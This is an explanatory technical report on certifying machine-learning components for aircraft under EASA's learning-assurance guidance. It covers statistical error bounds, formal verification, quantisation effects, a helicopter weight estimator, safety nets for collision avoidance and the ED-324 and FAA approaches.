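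Durand and colleagues give illustrative failure limits for an aircraft that lands using a camera. The limit for failing to detect the runway is 1 in 10,000 approaches, because other parts of the system monitor the detector. Showing that the detector meets this limit would take 30,000 failure-free approaches, a large number but one that an airline's cameras could record. The limit for a wrong latitude is 1 in 10 million approaches, which would take 30 million failure-free approaches to show. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the applicant would need about 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to collect them.

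Video frames from the same approach are not independent tests, because a model that copes with one frame will probably cope with the next. Suppose the detector succeeds throughout 100 one-minute approaches, filmed at ten frames a second. A system that failed on 3% of approaches would still have almost a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a failure, so the campaign supports a limit of only about 3% per approach, however many frames the camera records. Treating the 60,000 frames as independent would wrongly suggest a failure probability below 1 in 20,000 per frame.

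Extra frames do add some information about the error rate per frame. The usual correction divides the total number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors within an approach. If ρ is 0.1, the 60,000 frames provide about as much information as 985 independent ones. Approaches can be correlated too. If a crew flew all 100 to one runway on the same sunny afternoon, the campaign would provide almost no evidence about other airports or other weather.

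### Stability and robustness

The bounds so far concern average error, but under LM-12 and LM-13 the applicant also looks for particular inputs that the model handles badly. LM-12 covers stability, meaning that ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise should not change the output much anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, and EASA lists fog and snow, edge and corner cases, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" inputs designed to make the model fail. Engineers can use an optimisation program to search for adversarial inputs, then add them to the training data and retrain the model.

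The MLEAP team compared three approaches to these checks. Galibert and colleagues assess them roughly as follows:

| | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical testing | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics |
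| Whether the model can reach a forbidden output | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large models | Needs people | By sampling | Only locally |

The team recommends combining them to cover as much of the input space as possible. It tried such combinations on cases from aviation, space, cars and healthcare, and concluded that applicants can apply EASA's stability and robustness objectives.

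### Formal proof and the ForMuLA report

Formal methods can prove a property for every input in a region, including untested ones. One technique, abstract interpretation, passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose reading a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, reading b lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and a neuron calculates max(0, 2a − b + 0.5). Then 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so the neuron's output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If a warning requires an output above 1, no combination of readings in those ranges can trigger it.

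Ranges calculated this way become too wide. If a later neuron subtracts a from another copy of a, the true result is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Verification tools therefore split the problem into smaller pieces. For each max operation, they may also have to consider separately the case where it outputs zero and the case where it passes its value on. If 50 neurons could do either, there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Good tools rule out most of them early, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

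EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace explored these methods in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report published in April 2023. They used a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners demonstrated checks of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models. Cofer (2023), in the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that they checked monotonicity, for example that a stronger sign of wear never lengthens the estimated life.

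Collins also submitted the problem to an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the entry, which has three convolutional networks. Its robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 of a network's inputs, and its monotonicity properties cover input shifts of 5% to 20%. Both apply only near a randomly chosen test point. Other properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

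An applicant who proves robustness around individual points still needs statistics. If an applicant proved robustness around each of 1,000 independent test points, it could say with 95% confidence that the model is robust around at least 99.7% of the points it will encounter in operation. This assumes that the test points resemble those encountered in operation.

Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal tools handled only small networks of simple design. The tools have since advanced, and the 2026 competition included transformers and an image network with 138 million weights, but scale remains a problem. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 attempts to prove robustness for six image classifiers exceeded the 1,000-second limit. Engineers had trained these networks to make proofs possible. The largest images were 64 × 64 pixels, and each colour value in them could change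 by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale. A 512 × 512 image from a landing camera has 64 times as many values. Even a proof that tiny changes to each pixel are harmless would not show that the network can find a runway in rain.

The tools can make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without supplying a valid example. The winning tool solved 3,164 problems and had one such result. An applicant would therefore need to qualify its tool or confirm the result with another tool. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.

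Formal methods are most useful for networks with a few numerical inputs. Cofer describes an analysis that used the verification tool Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a kind of fault that random testing can easily miss.

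*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a more ambitious use of formal methods by Collins. Engineers divide the whole input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Where a proof fails, they add data and divide the region further. Collins completed this process for a neural network that performs an avionics function. The process produces a non-probabilistic generalisation bound, but it requires a small, bounded input space and a reference for the right answer throughout that space. Engineers have such a reference when a network replaces a table of collision-avoidance instructions, but not when its input could be any possible picture of a runway.

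### When operation differs from the test data

All the statistical bounds assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases met in operation. Suppose a landing system fails on 0.1% of clear approaches and 5% of hazy ones. If 2% of the test approaches are hazy, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%, and with 34,500 test cases the applicant can claim a failure rate below 1.2% at 99.9% confidence. If an operator then bases the aircraft where 40% of approaches are hazy, the same model's failure rate rises to about 2.1%. This exceeds the bound because the test cases no longer represent the conditions in operation.

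*CoDANN II* makes the guarantee conditional on inputs in operation fitting the distribution identified during development, and Cima and colleagues call this fit an essential prerequisite. The bound does not cover other distributions, so it offers passengers little assurance if haze on approach takes the inputs outside that distribution.

The applicant can deal with the haze by excluding it from the ODD or by giving a separate error rate for each condition. With separate rates, the claim remains valid when some conditions become more or less common, because anyone can recalculate the overall rate. This requires more data, and a margin of 0.01 for each of 20 conditions would need about 690,000 test cases. Neither measure helps with a condition that nobody listed, or with variation within a listed condition, such as thicker haze.

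Stress testing concentrates on difficult conditions. Durand and colleagues propose a statistical tool that searches a simulator for likely failures and weights each one by how often its conditions occur. If a hazard affects one landing in 10,000 and the system fails in half of those landings, random simulation would produce about one such failure in 20,000 landings. Simulating 1,000 landings that all include the hazard would produce about 500 failures, and multiplying that 50% rate by 1/10,000 gives the same answer with far fewer simulations. This can make very small probabilities measurable. However, if the hazard actually affects one landing in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, and running more simulations will not correct it.

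Formal proof answers the objection more completely, because a property proved for every input in a region holds regardless of how often each input occurs, though the guarantee covers only that region. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes formal guarantees as exact within their domain and statistical ones as approximate, and notes that both need renewed validation if the domain changes. An applicant may be able to prove what it needs across the whole ODD for a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, but it can't yet do so for a network that takes camera images.

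Galibert and colleagues argue that a generalisation bound is only one item of evidence. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers designed to contain the right one with a stated frequency. How much these additions help depends on what they assume. Like the bound, conformal prediction requires new data to resemble the data used to set it up, so a change in the weather could invalidate both. Flights at airports not used in development provide more independent support, since they can reveal a mistaken assumption about the data as well as a weakness in the model.

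## Installing the model and judging whether the evidence is enough

Most of the evidence so far comes from development computers. An aircraft's computer usually has less memory, a different processor and different software libraries. The applicant therefore converts the trained model into an inference model and then has to show that the earlier results still apply. Issue 02 sets 12 objectives for this work, IMP-01 to IMP-12.

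### What conversion can change

Some of the conversion is routine. Engineers freeze the weights, delete the parts of the program used only for training, and translate the model into a format that the aircraft's computer can run. If they do this correctly, the outputs stay the same.

Making the model smaller is riskier. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, and quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. If engineers store the bearing classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, over a range from −1 to 1, each weight can take only 255 values, about 0.008 apart, and the weight of −0.082 becomes −0.079. Each of the 64 neurons adds up 1,000 weighted readings. If the readings are close to 1 in size, the rounding errors in one neuron typically total about 0.07, but could reach almost 4 in the worst case. A worn bearing that scored just above the 0.5 threshold might then score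 just below it.

Identical weights can also give different results on different processors. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 as 5.61, subtracts 5.60 and gets 0.01. A processor with a "fused multiply-add" instruction rounds only once, after the subtraction, and gets 0.0088.

Under IMP-01, the applicant decides in advance how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Changes within this tolerance can be made during implementation, while larger ones have to go back through the learning steps. The boundary is not sharp, because EASA names quantisation as a change that may affect behaviour but lets engineers choose fixed-point arithmetic during implementation, which can also reduce precision. A generous tolerance would therefore let an applicant avoid repeating the learning steps.

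Existing hardware guidance covers ordinary processors and programmable chips, but not the peculiarities of graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict. EASA says these need their own guidance.

### Checking the inference model

An applicant can show that the evidence carries over by proving that the inference model keeps the trained model's properties (IMP-06). EASA expects this proof to need specific techniques, such as formal methods. The applicant also analyses the differences between the two computers (IMP-07), unless it verifies all the model's properties again on the aircraft's hardware. In either case, it runs the test set on the inference model and checks stability and robustness again (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Engineers then test the constituent on the target computer, first by itself and then within its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors (IMP-11).

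These checks compare the inference model with the trained one or reuse the same test set, so a fault in the data can pass through all of them. A classifier that had learned to recognise cold oil would still do so after a perfect conversion. DM-08, the final check of the data, is the last formal chance to catch such a fault before approval. The applicant reconsiders whether the ODD was right and whether the datasets met their requirements. Under LM-16, the applicant also confirms that the test procedures were correct and justifies any discrepancies in the results.

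### The helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic values. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built a neural network that estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each read 25 times at half-second intervals. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and predictions of when parts will wear out. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team took the network through the second half of the W, assuming assurance level C.

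| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 2,110 test cases | 1.9%, and below 2% at 99% confidence |
| Estimates account for over 80% of the variation in weight | Same test cases | 84.9%, and above 82.8% at 99% confidence |
| The smallest possible change to the inputs moves the normalised output by less than 0.001 | Statistical test | Met with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 16-bit integers |
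| No calculation exceeds its permitted range | Formal proof using ranges | Met |
| Output identical to the trained model's | Test cases on nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format | Met by eight |
| Calculation takes less than 1 millisecond | Measurements on two avionics processors | Speed was not a constraint, but the worst case was left for later |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, an average error of 1.9% is 190 kg. The requirement does not limit the error on any one flight. A model that was wrong by 100 kg on 95% of take-offs and by 1,900 kg on the rest would have the same average. The requirement on variation gives more weight to large errors, but it also sets no maximum for a single flight.

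The team had to alter the network to prove that its calculations stayed in range. In the original design, the network's internal memory can grow without limit. At each of the 25 moments, the network multiplies the old memory by one number and adds the product of two others. The team restricted all three numbers to between 0 and 1, so the memory can grow by at most 1 each time and never exceeds 25. This changes the model's behaviour, and the team notes that the network may need more training to meet its accuracy requirement.

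Only one combination failed to reproduce the trained model's output. It used fused multiply-add instructions, and a stricter compiler setting fixed the mismatch. The eight combinations that succeeded include 16-bit versions. A 16-bit integer cannot hold every 32-bit result, so the team presumably compared these with a 16-bit version of the trained model. If so, the accuracy figures would need a separate check for the 16-bit versions.

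Valot and colleagues did not calculate the worst-case execution time or build the planned detector for unfamiliar inputs. Their stability test covers rounding errors but not sensor noise, which EASA also asks about, and their robustness test covers numerical overflow rather than unusual flying conditions. They fairly describe the work as a good starting point for certification.

The helicopter team also stores the weights in a separate data file so that it can retrain the network without changing the code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) advise against this in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, because DO-178C would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. The team checks that the file is intact and that the weights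 stay within set limits. These checks guard against corrupted or oversized values but do not meet the requirement that the paper describes.

### What EASA would accept

Issue 02 limits where applicants can use machine learning, whatever evidence they have:

- For supervised learning, the AI/ML constituent cannot contain items at assurance level A or B, which leaves C and D.
- For unsupervised learning, only level D is acceptable.
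- Applicants cannot lower the assurance level of an item inside the constituent. Conventional designs can sometimes do this when an independent item guards against the same failure.

The helicopter estimator would fit within these limits at level C. But its missing detector is an unsupervised model, and the team intends to put both in the same constituent. If the detector also needed level C, EASA's current limits would rule it out.

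EASA says it set the limits because it lacks operational experience and because some of the hardest objectives have no accepted methods, and that it will revisit the limits. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions new techniques and Level 3 automation, but neither the announcement nor EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions a change to the limits. Issue 03 and the NPA are still proposals, so applicants should plan around the limits in Issue 02.

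### Monitors, backups and safety nets

When an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, it decides under SRM-01 whether the remaining risk requires extra protection. EASA suggests a monitor that checks the constituent's output and, if necessary, switches the system off and hands over to a conventional backup. For the helicopter, the old pessimistic weight calculation would be an obvious choice. Applicants cannot use such protection to make up for a weak safety assessment.

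A monitor's value depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the system's failures. Suppose a landing system fails once in 1,000 approaches and its monitor misses 1% of failures. With independent errors, an undetected failure would occur once in 100,000 approaches. But if haze causes 80% of the failures and also makes the monitor miss half of those, the rate rises to about one in 2,500. If the monitor also raises false alarms on 1% of good approaches, it will wrongly switch the system off about ten times for every real failure.

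A safety net instead corrects a network's known mistakes. Engineers run the network on every input in a finite list, compare its answers with a reference table, and store the correct answers in a smaller table wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two existing open-source, simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, one horizontal and one vertical. The reference table for the full system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

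| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and correction tables | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the reference answer for every input on the list. The team therefore argues that the generalisation gap is zero, which is a stronger result than the statistical bound LM-04 requires. Proposed Issue 03 splits that objective into a bound predicted in advance and a check afterwards, and Christensen and colleagues claim only that their method satisfies the check.

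The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and the software rounds each real encounter to the nearest listed input. The horizontal system lists 41 bearings for the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding could misplace an aircraft at the maximum range of 56,000 feet by about 4,400 feet. Another team's earlier safety net used formal proof to cover continuous regions between listed values, but only for encounters at the moment of closest approach with both aircraft's speeds fixed.

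The test case was also much smaller than a real system. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The team estimates that a full vertical system would have about 32 times as many inputs per network. With the same share of errors, its correction table would grow to about 7 GiB. The team proposes a more compact storage format that could reduce this to roughly 430 MiB, but the table would still fill most of the flight management computer's memory. Like Collins's method of formal proof, a safety net needs a reference answer for every input, which rules out camera images.

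### ED-324 and the American approach

The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and no notice of its publication had been found by early December.

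The draft standard largely matches EASA's approach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the draft uses the same W-shaped process and concept of a machine-learning constituent. They also report that its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The agency's main concerns are that the standard be ready in time for EASA's rules and that it cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

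The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed system, such as its precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes and level of confidence, and show that the system meets them. EASA asks for many of the same measurements, but as part of a longer list of process objectives.

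The two authorities also define unintended behaviour differently. The FAA uses the term for outputs on inputs outside the ODD, while EASA also includes behaviour inside it. Under the FAA's definition, a classifier that recognised cold oil instead of worn bearings would be showing intended behaviour on any recording inside the ODD, although its errors might still appear in the precision figures.

EASA started with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and generalise later. The FAA's first test case was a small level D network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, data, training and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. Both authorities want to start with less critical functions and with models that do not change in service, and neither relaxes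 its demands on a network just because it is part of a larger system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that companies may have to certify the same product twice. They recommend that both authorities recognise ED-324 once it is finished and run joint pilot projects in the meantime. Recognition alone would not settle the FAA's objection, because an applicant could follow the standard and still lack the measurements the FAA wants.

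### Is the evidence enough?

A sound process does not show how often a system will fail, but learning assurance also requires measured error rates, which the applicant passes to the safety assessment. This requirement is a better defence of learning assurance than the argument that DO-178C has the same limitation. Under DO-178C, reviewers can trace and check each line of code, which nobody can do for a network's weights.

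Whether those measurements are enough depends on how severe a failure would be. On large aeroplanes, a major failure should be less likely than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly in five weeks. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million, which would take the same fleet ten years to show. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B puts the boundary roughly where direct evidence becomes impractical, although EASA did not derive the boundary this way.

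Without traceability, engineers also can't rule out unintended behaviour by checking that every part of the program has a purpose. EASA's answer is to cover the operating conditions thoroughly and use explainability methods to look for signs that the model relies on the wrong features. These steps can make hidden faults less likely, but they cannot exclude them when the inputs are images and the conditions are too numerous to list. An independent backup is then more useful than another round of tests on the same data, because it can limit the harm from a fault that nobody has found.

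Dmitriev and colleagues argue that existing standards suffice for less critical systems (level D), provided the model is fixed and uses supervised learning. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the traceability problem does not arise. Engineers still write ordinary high-level requirements and test the finished software against them.

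Their argument shows that an applicant can comply with the standards, but it does not show that compliance would reveal bad data, such as the cold-climate recordings in the bearing example. The Collins project suggests that regulators want more, since the FAA considered evidence about data and training even for an advisory level D function. A shorter learning assurance process that kept the data checks would be a reasonable compromise at level D.

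Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the W because the model's own decisions affect which situations it encounters. If retraining makes a collision-avoidance model turn the aircraft earlier, the aircraft will face different encounters, and a test set recorded with the old model may no longer represent operation. The reward and the simulator also take over much of the role of labelled data, so errors in either can teach the model the wrong behaviour. Issue 02 defers reinforcement learning, and Proposed Issue 03 adds it. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

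Issue 02 does not yet cover large language models, which cause different difficulties. An applicant that adapts an existing model did not collect its original training data and usually cannot show that the data met any quality requirements. Free text has no short list of parameters from which to build an ODD, and several answers to a question may be acceptable. Some of the evidence would still apply, including error bounds calculated from an independent test set. An applicant could calculate such a bound for a narrow task with restricted inputs and outputs, such as sorting maintenance reports into fixed categories, but this would be much harder for an assistant that answers any question a pilot might ask.
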